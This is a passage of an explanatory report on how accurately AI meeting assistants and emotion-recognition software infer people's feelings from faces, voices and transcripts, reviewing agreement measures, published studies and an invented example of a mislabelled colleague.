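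Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance. In the example, the detector matches the truth 89.5% of the time, while random labels assigned at the same overall rates would match it about 83% of the time. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible, here about 0.39. Two of the researchers in the webcam study agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77 when sorting diary entries into positive, negative and neutral. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), outsiders who labelled the emotions in people's posts agreed with the writers themselves at kappas of only 0 to 0.45.

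Kappa suits categories such as "frustrated" and "calm". For ratings on a scale, many studies use the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. It is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls when one rater consistently scores higher than the other. Suppose five people rate their own tension as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an observer gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The ordinary correlation is 1 because the observer's ratings preserve the exact differences between people, but the CCC is only 0.5 because every rating is two points too high.

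In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) compared speakers' ratings of their own emotions with observers' ratings, using the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), on which 1 is perfect agreement. For unacted monologues, the CCC was about 0.3 for valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and about zero for activation (how stirred up the speaker felt). Observers in this dataset therefore had some sense of valence but couldn't judge activation, which a label like "frustrated" partly depends on.

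### If people misjudge their own feelings

All of this treats self-report as the standard, and self-reports can be wrong. People may lack words for a feeling or fail to notice it, and at work they have reasons to hide it. Mei may have said she was relieved only to smooth things over. When a detector and a person disagree, the detector could be right, but a study that scores it against self-reports would count its answer as an error.

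Suppose the 50 "real" cases in the example above were the people who said they were frustrated. If 28 of the 95 people with false labels had been frustrated but denied it, the detector's precision would rise from 30% to 50%. Nobody could tell from the self-reports alone whether that had happened.

People also change their accounts of how they felt. Kaur and colleagues asked 15 workers at a technology company to keep a diary of their feelings for a day while webcam software labelled their facial expressions. The software's developers reported about 87% accuracy for its approach, which was trained on labels from crowdworkers. The researchers sorted the diary entries and the software's main labels into positive, negative or neutral, and found that they matched only 35.4% of the time. The match rose to 58.6% when the researchers allowed for brief changes in expression and for what people were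 working on. Yet when participants saw charts of their day in an interview, they judged 85% of the data points accurate.

The charts may have reminded participants of moments that a half-hourly diary had missed, but may also have persuaded them that the software was right. The 85% is weaker evidence for emotion detection than it seems, because participants had expected little of the software and were judging its record of their computer activity along with the emotion labels. The study was also small and covered people working alone at their desks far more than people in meetings.

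The timing of self-ratings may matter too. In a dataset of acted conversations that El-Tawil and colleagues examined, speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings. Their ratings agreed with observers' much more closely than in the monologues, with a CCC of 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. The researchers think the delay probably explains much of the difference. People who watch themselves on video are partly acting as observers. In a fair test of a meeting assistant, participants would therefore report how they felt privately, soon after the meeting and before they see any label.

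Self-reports have weaknesses, but those don't make anyone else's guess more accurate, and researchers have no better instrument, even among physical measurements. Barrett and colleagues report that blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same during anger. To show that a bodily pattern indicates anger, researchers must first know who is angry, and they usually find out by asking. Observers sometimes have good reason to doubt a self-report, as when someone shouts that they are not angry. In that case, the notes can say that the person shouted and denied being angry.

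The objection also weakens the case for emotion inference more than the case for quotation, because a quotation only reports what a person said. If even Mei's own account can't settle whether she was relieved, a developer has no sound way to show that its assistant is right when it writes a sentence like "Mei was relieved."

### How accurate a named statement should be

Precision is the accuracy measure that matters for a work record, because a reader sees only the labels the assistant writes. The developer should measure it against private self-reports from real meetings, with the feeling occurring at its usual rate. If half the speakers in a test set were frustrated, the same detection rates would give a precision of about 89%, far higher than the detector would achieve in use.

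How precise the label needs to be depends on how it is used. Suppose the assistant privately suggested that Ben check on Priya. At 30% precision, she would be six times as likely to be frustrated as a randomly chosen participant, and if the suggestion was wrong, Ben would have made an unnecessary call. That precision might be good enough for this purpose, though Priya might still object to software guessing at her mood.

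A sentence in shared notes needs to meet a much higher standard, because it names her and sits beside decisions and deadlines that readers take as fact. Requiring nine in ten labels to be correct would be modest, since one in ten statements about a named person would still be false. To meet that requirement in the example without missing more real cases, the detector could wrongly flag only about 4 of the 950 people who weren't frustrated, or less than 0.5%, compared with 10% now.

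A developer could also raise precision by having the assistant label an emotion only when the evidence is very strong. The assistant would then miss more people who really were frustrated, but this is usually acceptable in meeting notes because the summary can still report what they objected to and asked for. A false label is worse because the reader has nothing in the notes to correct it with.

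## Reading emotions from faces and voices

Since most face and voice classifiers learn from observers' labels, their usefulness for judging a colleague's feelings depends on how closely expressions follow feelings.

### From a recording to a label

The webcam software that Kaur and colleagues tested follows the usual steps for reading faces. One neural network finds the face in each video frame, and the software marks the positions of key facial features. Another network then produces seven numbers between 0 and 1, one each for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and contempt. The software subtracts their sum from 1 and calls the remainder "neutral". If anger gets 0.2, contempt gets 0.1 and the rest get 0, neutral gets 0.7. To label a five-minute period, the researchers averaged each number over that period and chose the label with the highest average.

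The network learned to produce these numbers from crowdworkers who labelled faces, so an output of 75% fear and 25% anger roughly predicts how a group of crowdworkers would divide their votes. It doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that the person is afraid.

Other systems identify facial movements first, such as a lowered brow or raised lip corners. According to Barrett and colleagues, software agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time when people posed facing the camera in good light. In a 2017 contest using everyday images, accuracy was below 83%. Software has probably improved since then, but even if it detected every movement perfectly, it could establish only that Dana lowered her brow, not what she felt.

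*ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that classifies emotion in speech using WavLM, a network already trained on unlabelled speech. WavLM turns each short slice of the sound wave into a list of numbers. The system combines the lists from up to ten seconds of speech, giving some slices more weight than others, and calculates a score for each of eight emotion categories, including neutral.

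Inferring an emotion from a recording takes two steps. Annotators make the first inference, from "Dana lowered her brow" to "Dana looks angry", and the network learns to imitate them. The second inference is that Dana is angry because she looks angry, and no part of the software calculates whether that is true. A developer makes this inference by naming the output "anger", or a language model makes it by turning that label into "Dana was angry".

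### How often faces match feelings

Angry people scowl about 25% of the time on average, according to Barrett in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. At other times they might cry, smile or widen their eyes. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. An essay republished by Pocket gives a figure of about 35%, which includes partial scowls.

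Even 35% would be low for a detector. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people in meetings are angry and a quarter of them scowl. Software that detected every scowl would find 12 or 13 of the angry people. If a tenth of the other 950 people scowled while concentrating, it would also flag 95 people who weren't angry, and only about 12% of its "angry" labels would be right. The one-tenth is an assumption because most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion, as Barrett and colleagues point out.

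In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined the results of many studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. People feeling one of these emotions showed the full expression predicted by basic-emotion theory in about 13% of cases, and at least part of it in 23%. The correlation between how strongly people reported feeling the emotion and how strongly they expressed it was 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that these emotions don't reliably occur together with their predicted expressions.

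A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It argues that the association is as much as 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. It also objects to some choices about which studies to include. For example, the main analysis of happiness left out studies of "amusement", and the reply argues that a broader selection would have produced a stronger association.

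The two sides are partly answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 can be large for social psychology but still of little use for labelling one person's emotion. If feelings and expressions both followed a bell curve, someone with a stronger-than-average expression would have a stronger-than-average feeling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The reply is good evidence that faces carry information about emotion, but an assistant would need a much stronger link between expression and feeling to justify writing "Dana was angry".

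This kind of meta-analysis compares faces with independent evidence of emotion, which is the relevant comparison for a meeting assistant. However, many of the experiments took place in laboratories, and people's expressions can change depending on who they are with. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of 55 winning judo fighters that looked for Duchenne smiles, which also raise the cheeks and wrinkle the corners of the eyes. Many people regard these smiles as a sign of genuine happiness. Only eight of the winners made one, and all eight were interacting with other people at the time. If the same is true in meetings, Priya's smile may depend more on whom she is talking to than on how she feels.

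Posed expressions match the predicted patterns more closely than spontaneous ones do, so a classifier can score well on posed pictures and badly in a meeting. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, even actors posing for photographs in response to detailed scenarios portrayed only three of 13 emotion categories with moderate reliability and specificity: fear, happiness and surprise. Some other emotions may have no distinctive facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as likely examples.

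### Similar expressions around the world

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to label facial expressions in six million videos from 144 countries, then checked which expressions tended to appear in which contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions. The associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world.

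That is strong evidence that many cultures share patterns of facial expression. But the 70% measures how similar those patterns are between regions, not how often the network identified people's emotions correctly. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports that the network learned from human observers' ratings of 186,744 videos, and ZME Science reports that the raters were English speakers in India.

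The study did not check what the people in its six million videos felt. Guests may smile at weddings because they are happy or because other guests expect it, and the results would be the same either way. The findings also fit part of Barrett's argument, because if expressions depend on context, an observer needs to know the context to interpret them.

For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers showed 2,185 evocative videos to people in North America, Europe and Japan and asked them how they felt. Facial movements predicted the average feeling about each video very accurately, but expressions varied widely between individuals.

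Averages across many people are much easier to predict than one person's reaction because individual differences partly cancel out. If 100 people watch a funny video, some will laugh, some will smile and some will keep a straight face. Their faces together may show that the video was funny, but one straight face shows very little. This result supports estimating how a large audience reacted to a presentation, if the software has been shown to work on calls. It gives much less support to a claim about how Dana felt, or how a meeting of six people felt.

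Observers may also disagree about what a face means. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found many shared meanings across six countries, but people in some countries associated certain expressions with contemplation, while people in others associated them with doubt. A meeting summary could therefore describe a colleague as opposing a proposal when they were thinking about it.

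### A day of webcam labels at work

The one-day webcam and diary study by Kaur and colleagues, now four years old, is the closest of these studies to ordinary office work. Its 15 participants mostly had research roles and no more than two meetings that day. A webcam sat on top of each person's monitor, the software collected 104 hours of data, and participants wrote 331 diary entries about their feelings and tasks.

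For 215 of those entries, the researchers also had webcam data, and they compared each entry with the software's label for the nearest five minutes. The two matched 35.4% of the time, barely better than the 33% or so expected from choosing among positive, negative and neutral at random. In many of the errors, people reported a positive feeling but the software's label was neutral or negative.

The task was difficult partly because people show little emotion in front of a computer. For 11 of the 15 participants, "neutral" was the strongest label all day. The researchers therefore looked for "spikes", moments when an emotion rose above that person's average for the day, and ignored emotions that were present almost constantly. This raised the match only to 36.3%.

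They then added information about what people were doing. The interviews had shown that the software often gave negative labels to people who were absorbed in their work and felt good about it. So if someone was using the mouse and keyboard more than usual and leaning towards the screen, the researchers changed a negative or neutral label to positive. The match rose to 58.6%.

Nearly all of that improvement came from a rule about activity at the computer, since changing how the researchers read the face had added less than one percentage point. They developed the rule with the same 15 people they tested it on, so it might work less well for others. When they applied it to the software's main labels instead of the spikes, the match fell to 30.2%. The rule would make little sense in a meeting, where someone who leans in and types quickly may be taking notes or answering an angry email.

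The participants' explanations show how physical circumstances can produce an emotion label. One participant, who was short and sat far from the screen, was always looking up at it, and the software often labelled this "anger". Another glanced sideways whenever someone walked past the office and suspected that this caused the spikes in "contempt". But the software sometimes detected things the diary missed. One participant had forgotten to record finding an exciting research paper and remembered it only when the interviewer asked about several spikes of "surprise".

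Newer software might distinguish a yawn from surprise or correct for the camera angle. It would still have trouble with people who look angry when they concentrate, because it would detect an angry expression even if it read their faces more accurately.

*Mirror Hearts* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a later webcam study, found a similar mismatch. Thirty-two students watched a 15-minute video about augmented reality, then used emojis to report how they had felt. The software detected about as many pleasant, high-energy states, such as excitement, as unpleasant, low-energy ones, such as boredom. In the students' own reports, the ratio averaged about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the pleasant states. One student thought he looked bored in the captured images but said he had been "pretty intrigued".

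The students may have underreported boredom, since a third of them said that memory and attention affected what they noticed and reported. The researchers also designed the study to help students reflect on their learning, not to measure the software's accuracy. Still, a student watching a video alone is much like someone listening silently to a long online presentation, whose bored-looking face may be equally misleading.

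### Natural speech

*Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) notes that researchers have developed and tested most speech emotion recognition systems on controlled or partly controlled recordings, often with acted emotions and little background noise.

A 2025 competition hosted by Interspeech, a speech technology conference, used natural speech instead. According to the conference, the recordings came from a collection of more than 324 hours of conversational speech. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* reports that the speech came from podcasts and that 93 research teams took part. One task was to assign each clip to one of eight categories.

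The organizers' baseline system had an average F1 score of 32.9%. The system built by Dutta and colleagues scored 41.8% and came fourth of 166 entries. It reached 44.0% after they finished training one of its parts, which they describe as the best published result. The test set contained equal numbers of clips from each category, so random guessing would score about 12.5%. The classifiers therefore found real patterns in the speech, but they still made many errors.

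The scores also varied widely between emotions. These are F1 scores on a separate set of clips that the researchers used during development:

| Category | Best model using only audio | All five models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 63% | 63% |
| Sad | 51% | 56% |
| Angry | 51% | 51% |
| Surprise | 37% | 43% |
| Neutral | 37% | 40% |
| Disgust | 32% | 36% |
| Fear | 17% | 26% |
| Contempt | 14% | 23% |

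The combined system takes a majority vote among models that use audio, an automatic transcript or both. Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), who organized the competition, also highlight combining audio and text as effective. So a product that advertises voice analysis may get part of its result from the words spoken.

Neutral speech matters most for meetings because it is probably the most common kind, but the combined system scored only 40% on it. Testing on equal numbers of clips for each emotion also makes labels for rare emotions look more reliable than they would be in use. If the system's precision and recall for anger were both 51% on those clips, it would wrongly label about 7% of the other clips as angry. In a meeting where 5% of the speech was angry, the same error rates would lower its precision for anger to about 28%.

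All of these scores measure agreement with perceived emotion, because listeners supplied the labels. Dutta and colleagues also left out clips on which the listeners reached no consensus. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, included such clips in their training data and won the competition's other task, predicting ratings on emotional scales. Listeners would disagree about many remarks made in meetings, so a meeting assistant needs a way to give no label.

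General-purpose models that accept audio could replace these specialized systems. Dutta and colleagues tested one, SALMONN, and it scored 18.6% without training for the task and 37.7% with it. SALMONN is old by current standards, and newer models may do much better. But the Qwen models tested on sarcasm in 2026 relied partly on a stereotype of how sarcastic people sound. Better agreement with listeners also wouldn't close the gap between listeners and speakers that El-Tawil and colleagues found.

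### What video calls change

Podcast speakers talk at length into a microphone, but most people in a meeting listen most of the time, often on mute. If Dana speaks for 20 seconds in an hour-long meeting, a voice classifier has evidence about her from less than 1% of it. It also has no evidence from the moments users are most likely to ask about, because someone who asks how Dana took the news usually wants to know how she reacted while another person was speaking.

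A colleague's face might offer more evidence of her emotions if her camera is on, but the image may be small. If an assistant records a 25-person call in a five-by-five grid at 1,280 by 720 pixels, each person gets at most 256 by 144 pixels, and a face a third of that height is 48 pixels tall. Compression and poor lighting can remove more detail. Software that receives each person's video separately may get a clearer image, but the quality still depends on their camera and connection.

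Many people also look away from the camera. Dana may have the call on a laptop and the project plan on a larger monitor beside it, so the camera records her from the side whenever she checks the plan. An assistant that lowers engagement scores when people look away would lower hers for reading the document under discussion. A camera below her face also changes how her brow and mouth appear, as the participant who looked up at the screen found with the opposite angle.

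In conference rooms, several people share a camera and a microphone, so the software must also work out whose face and voice it is analysing before it can label anyone's emotions. Kaur and colleagues had to discard data from other people's faces for 4 of their 15 participants, who worked in shared or open offices. An assistant that confuses two people could attach one person's laugh to another person's name.

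When participants have both the camera and the microphone off, the assistant has no face or voice to analyze, and it should report that instead of treating silence as boredom. Averages can hide this gap, because a "positive" score for the team may come entirely from the three people who kept their cameras on.

Even a correct emotion label can mislead, because the notes connect the emotion to the meeting. If an email on Dana's other screen annoyed her and she frowned, the assistant might write "Dana was annoyed about the new deadline."

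## Reading emotions from transcripts with language models

Most meeting summaries are based on text alone. When a language model writes "Dana was frustrated" from a transcript, it draws on its training text, in which people often describe one another's feelings. Some of that text is fiction, where the narrator usually knows what a character feels, but a meeting assistant can only infer Dana's feelings from the transcript.

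### Labels compared with the writers' own

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who supplied 729 of their own recent posts and labelled each one, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labelled every post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of those. Five language models available in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

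| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models' advantage came from recall, meaning they identified more of the emotions the authors reported. Their precision, or how often they were right when they named an emotion, was the same as that of similar people, so better recall doesn't make the emotion words in a summary more trustworthy. At a precision of 0.38, a summary that gave each of six colleagues one emotion would be right about two of them.

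Some of the errors were probably minor. With 28 categories, a model that chose "joy" when the post's writer chose "excitement" got no credit. The averages also gave rare emotions as much weight as common ones. But in other ways the task was easier than reading emotions from a meeting. Writers labelled the emotions they thought their posts expressed, not feelings they had kept to themselves, and more than half of the posts included images. People often post because they have a feeling to share, but in meetings they often have reasons to hide their feelings. Newer models may also do better.

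Models and people did best on posts with explicit wording, such as "happy" in a post whose author reported joy. They did badly when the wording gave few clues. For example, one author introduced a pet dove by name and species, and reported love, excitement and optimism. Other authors used emotional language but labelled their posts "neutral". Dana's "I've raised this deadline three times now" could likewise be strongly worded without strong feeling behind it. "Neutral", probably the most common state in meetings, was among the hardest categories for both models and people.

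Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made little practical difference, and the median F1 stayed at 0.4. Using a second model to check the first may not help much either. Li and colleagues found that the models generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, so a second model could easily miss the first one's mistake.

### Feelings reported during a conversation

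Social media posts lack the back-and-forth of a meeting. Tanaka, Uehara and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Transcription in Conversation*, came closer by having pairs of people chat by text in Japanese. One person described a personal experience, and the other responded. Immediately after each message, the sender described in writing what they were feeling. The 199 participants produced 1,002 chats and 10,020 of these descriptions.

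Language models then read each chat up to a given message and described the sender's feelings. Another model split each description into single claims, such as "I am angry that my feelings are not understood", and checked each claim against the sender's own account. GPT-4.1, given instructions but no examples, had a precision of about 15% and a recall of 42%.

Much of the problem was that GPT-4.1 made too many claims. It made an average of 3.4 about each message, while the senders' own descriptions contained about 1.4. When the researchers added four examples to the prompt, it made about two claims per message, its precision rose to 21% and its recall fell to 27%. A smaller model that they trained on the dataset made about as many claims as the senders did. It had the highest precision, at 28.5%, but found only a fifth of what the senders reported.

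If a model named the right emotion but added a reason the sender hadn't mentioned, the claim counted as unsupported. That is a strict way to score guesses about mood, but it suits meeting notes, which tend to include a reason, as in "frustrated about the deadline". The results may not fully apply to current workplace assistants, because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and a chat with a sympathetic stranger differs from a project review. Still, they suggest that an assistant told to write less about feelings would be wrong less often but still wouldn't be right most of the time.

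### When the subject matters to the speaker

El-Tawil and colleagues trained models on observers' emotion ratings of podcast speech, then tested whether the models could predict how speakers rated their own feelings in unacted monologues of about two minutes each. The models that read transcripts predicted observers' ratings of valence fairly well, with a CCC of 0.62 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their CCC fell to about 0.31 against the speakers' own ratings. A general-purpose language model, gpt-oss-20B, did about as well on the speakers' ratings, at 0.34, without training for the task.

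Every model scored close to zero when predicting the speakers' activation ratings. Transcripts make activation even harder to predict because people convey it mainly through their voices. A model that used the audio predicted the observers' activation ratings with a CCC of 0.48, but the text models reached only 0.11. "Disappointed" and "furious" differ largely in activation, so a transcript gives an assistant little basis for choosing between them.

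The researchers then had gpt-oss-20B score each monologue from 1 to 5 for its personal significance to the speaker, considering, for example, whether the events were real or hypothetical. At the highest level, the same model's predictions of valence matched the speakers' ratings with a CCC of 0.8. The CCC was 0.49 at the next level and near zero at the two lowest. In acted conversations, it was 0.7 and 0.65 at the two highest levels and about 0.25 at the lowest.

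This is the best evidence that a language model can sometimes tell how a person feels from their words. When people talk about something important to them, their words often show whether the experience was pleasant. But a model assigned the significance scores, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand. With 273 monologues in total, the group with the highest significance scores may have been small. The CCC also tends to rise when the feelings in a group vary widely. If people describing important events range from delight to grief, a model can score well by telling those extremes apart.

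Most meeting talk probably belongs near the bottom of that scale. In the invented release meeting, "The payment tests are still failing" is about software. Priya's reminder that she gave up part of a Saturday to fix the last release is more personal. *Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition* describes the meetings in AMI, a widely used research collection, as mostly neutral in emotion. But participants in AMI's product design meetings were playing assigned roles, and people whose own jobs and weekends are at stake may feel more.

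A text model is probably most accurate, at least about whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, in meetings that matter a great deal to the people in them, such as one in which a manager announces layoffs. But its guess adds little there, because readers already know that people who lost their jobs were unhappy. They might want to know whether someone was angry, frightened or resigned, and a label of "unpleasant" doesn't distinguish between those feelings.

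### Why high test scores don't settle the question

Language models do very well on tests of emotional intelligence, which measure how well people understand and handle emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five published tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies, many of whom were students. Two of the tests mainly involved naming a person's emotion, and the other three involved choosing a good way to deal with one.

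In one test item, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace. Test-takers choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The test's designers based the correct answers on appraisal theory. The answer here is presumably relief, because something unpleasant has ended.

Alfonso is fictional, so he has no real feelings to check the answer key against. The item also states the most important fact, that the supervisor was unpleasant, while a transcript often leaves out what an event means to the people involved. The correct answer only has to be the most likely one, but a real Alfonso might be sad because his unpleasant supervisor always protected the team's budget.

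A similar item could describe how Priya advises against a release, her manager overrules her, and she may have to work at the weekend. The test could reasonably mark a model correct for choosing "frustration", even if Priya was not frustrated.

Better models can't fully remove this problem. Suppose 100 people said what Priya said, in meetings with identical transcripts, and 45 were frustrated, 30 were tired and 25 were amused. A model that knew these proportions and had to name one emotion would choose "frustrated" every time, and it would be wrong about 55 people. To do better, it would need information beyond the transcript, such as a recording, a record of how Priya usually talks, or an answer from Priya.

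Newer models also make mistakes on tests with answer keys. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested seven models on 1,000 short scenes in which the same event pleases one person and upsets another. In one scene, Maya wins a store raffle and Lena, the runner-up, argues with the staff about the result. A language model wrote the scenes while avoiding about 70 emotional words and phrases. Two people labelled each scene and settled their disagreements by discussion.

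The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average F1 of 67.3%, even though the answer options showed which person's reaction was positive and included only five emotions to choose from. The two annotators' original labels scored 93.0% against the final answers, but the annotators had an advantage because they had also written those answers.

GPT-5.5 overused some labels. It found 96% of the cases of relief, but only 42% of its "relief" labels were correct, and it often chose relief where the annotators had chosen joy or gratitude. It also overused embarrassment, though less severely. A company-wide assistant with this tendency might describe people as relieved whenever a problem goes away, and after hundreds of summaries, readers could mistake the repetition for a pattern in how staff feel.

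The two text studies that checked models against people's own accounts of single posts or messages used models from 2024 and early 2025. Bommana and colleagues tested newer models but checked them against annotators' answers, so a higher score wouldn't show that a model is right about a colleague's emotions.

Readers also can't easily spot a wrong label, because it may be as convincing as the correct one. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), three expert coders compared the emotions a language model predicted from written excerpts with the emotions the writers had disclosed. The coders chose the model's label in 43.7% of cases and the writer's in 40.0%. When they preferred the model's label, it was often because it was more specific or fitted the definition of the emotion better. So if a manager reads that Priya was "exasperated" and finds it convincing, that is only weak evidence that she was.

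### Apparent and hidden emotions

People at work often express displeasure politely, and models have particular trouble recognizing it when they do. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models separately on apparent emotions, which speakers express openly, and hidden emotions, which differ from the literal meaning of the words because the speaker is being sarcastic, passive-aggressive or polite. The test had 60 items of each kind, in both English and Chinese. The models chose from a list of 62 emotions and got credit only for exactly matching the experts' answer.

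| Model | English, apparent | English, hidden | Chinese, apparent | Chinese, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 32% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 38% | 67% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 33% | 67% | 48% |

No model scored above 38% on hidden emotions in English. The drop from apparent to hidden emotions was smaller in Chinese, which suggests that part of the English result may come from the test, since the researchers chose the list of emotions partly for its relevance to Chinese. With 62 options, some wrong answers were also close to the right one. But all nine models did worse on hidden emotions in both languages.

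In one item set at work, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without suggesting any changes, and the junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The experts' answer was aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose "grievance". The experts' answer makes the junior colleague seem to be pushing back, while the models' answer makes them seem hurt. A real person in that position might just have wanted suggestions. An assistant can avoid choosing among these readings by writing that the junior colleague asked for specific suggestions, which is true in every case.

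Priya's "I'm sure it'll be great" would be a hidden-emotion item, so it is the line a model is most likely to misread, even though it also gives the most reason to comment on her mood.

Models are more dependable when the evidence is in the words. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts and models rate 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other (median weighted kappa of 0.60 versus 0.58).

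The experts agreed well on whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice or encouraged the other person to say more (a kappa of 0.69 for each), but much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings and experiences (0.29). Kumar and colleagues point out that transcripts don't show intentions, so raters have to guess them. By the same reasoning, a model should be good at noting that Ben offered to call Priya, and worse at judging whether he was worried about her or wanted to smooth things over.

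### Errors in the words and the speakers

So far, the models have worked from accurate transcripts, but meeting software sometimes gets the words or the speakers wrong. Suppose it assigns line 7 of the release meeting to Priya instead of Mei. The transcript now has Priya saying, "Thank you. I'm relieved, honestly," just after she gives way. An assistant that only quotes people's own statements about their feelings would write "Priya said she was relieved". This is false and makes her look pleased with a decision she opposed. It is especially misleading because readers have good reason to trust a quoted self-report. An assistant that quotes someone's feelings should therefore link to that moment in the recording so that readers can hear who is speaking.

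One wrong word can have a similar effect. If the software transcribes "I'd say no" in line 2 as "I'd say so", Priya's objection becomes agreement. If it adds "not" to line 6, her remark becomes "I'm not sure it'll be great", which expresses open doubt instead of possible sarcasm.

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that a language model writing a summary can correct or compensate for some transcription and speaker-attribution errors. This is more likely to work for people's positions than for their feelings. If line 2 says "I'd say so", the rest of the line and Priya's proposal of Tuesday show that the transcript contains an error. But a single remark may be the only evidence of her feelings, and nothing else in the transcript rules out that she was relieved.

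The model can also add its own errors. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) developed a system at Microsoft to find questions that meeting assistants answer badly. They used it on transcripts of 20 product design, research and parliamentary meetings. GPT-5.2-chat gave poor answers to 5.2% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to 15.3%. The system concentrated on weak spots, so everyday failure rates are probably lower. It also filtered out questions asking for opinions, so the study doesn't measure how often assistants misjudge feelings.

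Even so, the same kinds of failure could distort a description of someone's mood. Across the three models tested, 27% of the failures were overconfident paraphrases of vague remarks. Summarizing Priya's "Fine" as "Priya was happy to release on Friday" would be this kind of failure. Another 16% of the failures attributed something to the wrong speaker, and 13% presented a tentative discussion as a firm decision. In 4%, the model got someone's reasons wrong, for example by citing cost when the speaker had been talking about appearance.

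For GPT-5.2-chat, errors about the speaker made up 11% of the failures, or roughly one in every 180 questions. Any one user would rarely see such an error, but a large company could see them every day. The model also failed more often on product design meetings (7.0%), which are closer to most office meetings, than on parliamentary ones (3.4%), where people take turns more formally.

A summary can mislead even when every part of it comes from the transcript. *DIAL-SUMMER* calls one such error "wrong linking", where a summary connects things that don't belong together. "Mei was relieved that the last release went fine" combines Mei's statement in line 7 with Ben's in line 3, but Mei never connected them. *DIAL-SUMMER* also lists presenting remarks in the wrong order as an error. If a summary puts "Fine. Ship it Friday" before Mei's decision, Priya appears to have agreed freely, when Mei had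 already overruled her.

### From a whole meeting to one adjective

"Priya was frustrated" also leaves out when the feeling began, how long it lasted and what caused it. Some researchers try to preserve that detail by tracking emotions through a conversation. *Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition* describes a system that first gives each remark one of seven labels, such as neutral, happiness or frustration. Language models then summarize the conversation by topic and by participant, and combine the results.

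To score how well a summary preserves each person's emotions, the researchers merge consecutive identical labels. If Dana makes 30 neutral remarks, one frustrated remark and ten more neutral ones, the sequence becomes "neutral, frustration, neutral", so one remark out of 41 makes up a third of it. Merging labels is reasonable for studying how emotions change, but a developer who used the score to improve a meeting assistant could end up with summaries that exaggerate brief moments.

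The AMI meetings also had no human emotion labels, so the researchers used another model's predictions instead. A high score on those meetings would mean that the summary matched those predictions, regardless of what the participants felt.

Priya speaks only three times in the release meeting. A system like this might label her first remark neutral and her second frustrated. Ben, who heard her third remark, "I'm sure it'll be great," thought she was upset, but the system might take it literally and label it happy. A language model could then turn the three labels into the sentence "Priya was frustrated at first but ended the meeting happy with the plan."

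## What a wrong label does to a colleague, and who is mislabelled most

Suppose the assistant writes "Priya was frustrated about the Friday date" in the release meeting notes when she was only tired. Mei and Ben heard her themselves, so the sentence will probably do little to change their impression of her. It matters more to readers who weren't at the meeting and have nothing to compare it with.

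### From the notes to the annual review

Leah, Priya's manager, missed the meeting and reads the notes that afternoon. She gathers that Priya was in a bad mood, but not that the payment tests were failing. She doesn't mention it to Priya. Seven months later, while writing annual reviews, she asks the assistant how Priya has handled deadlines. It finds the sentence, along with two like it from other meetings, and answers that Priya "was often frustrated by deadlines". In the review, Leah writes that Priya needs to stay positive under pressure.

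Nobody in this invented example means Priya any harm, but a feeling that would have passed within the hour is treated first as a habit and then as a fault in her character.

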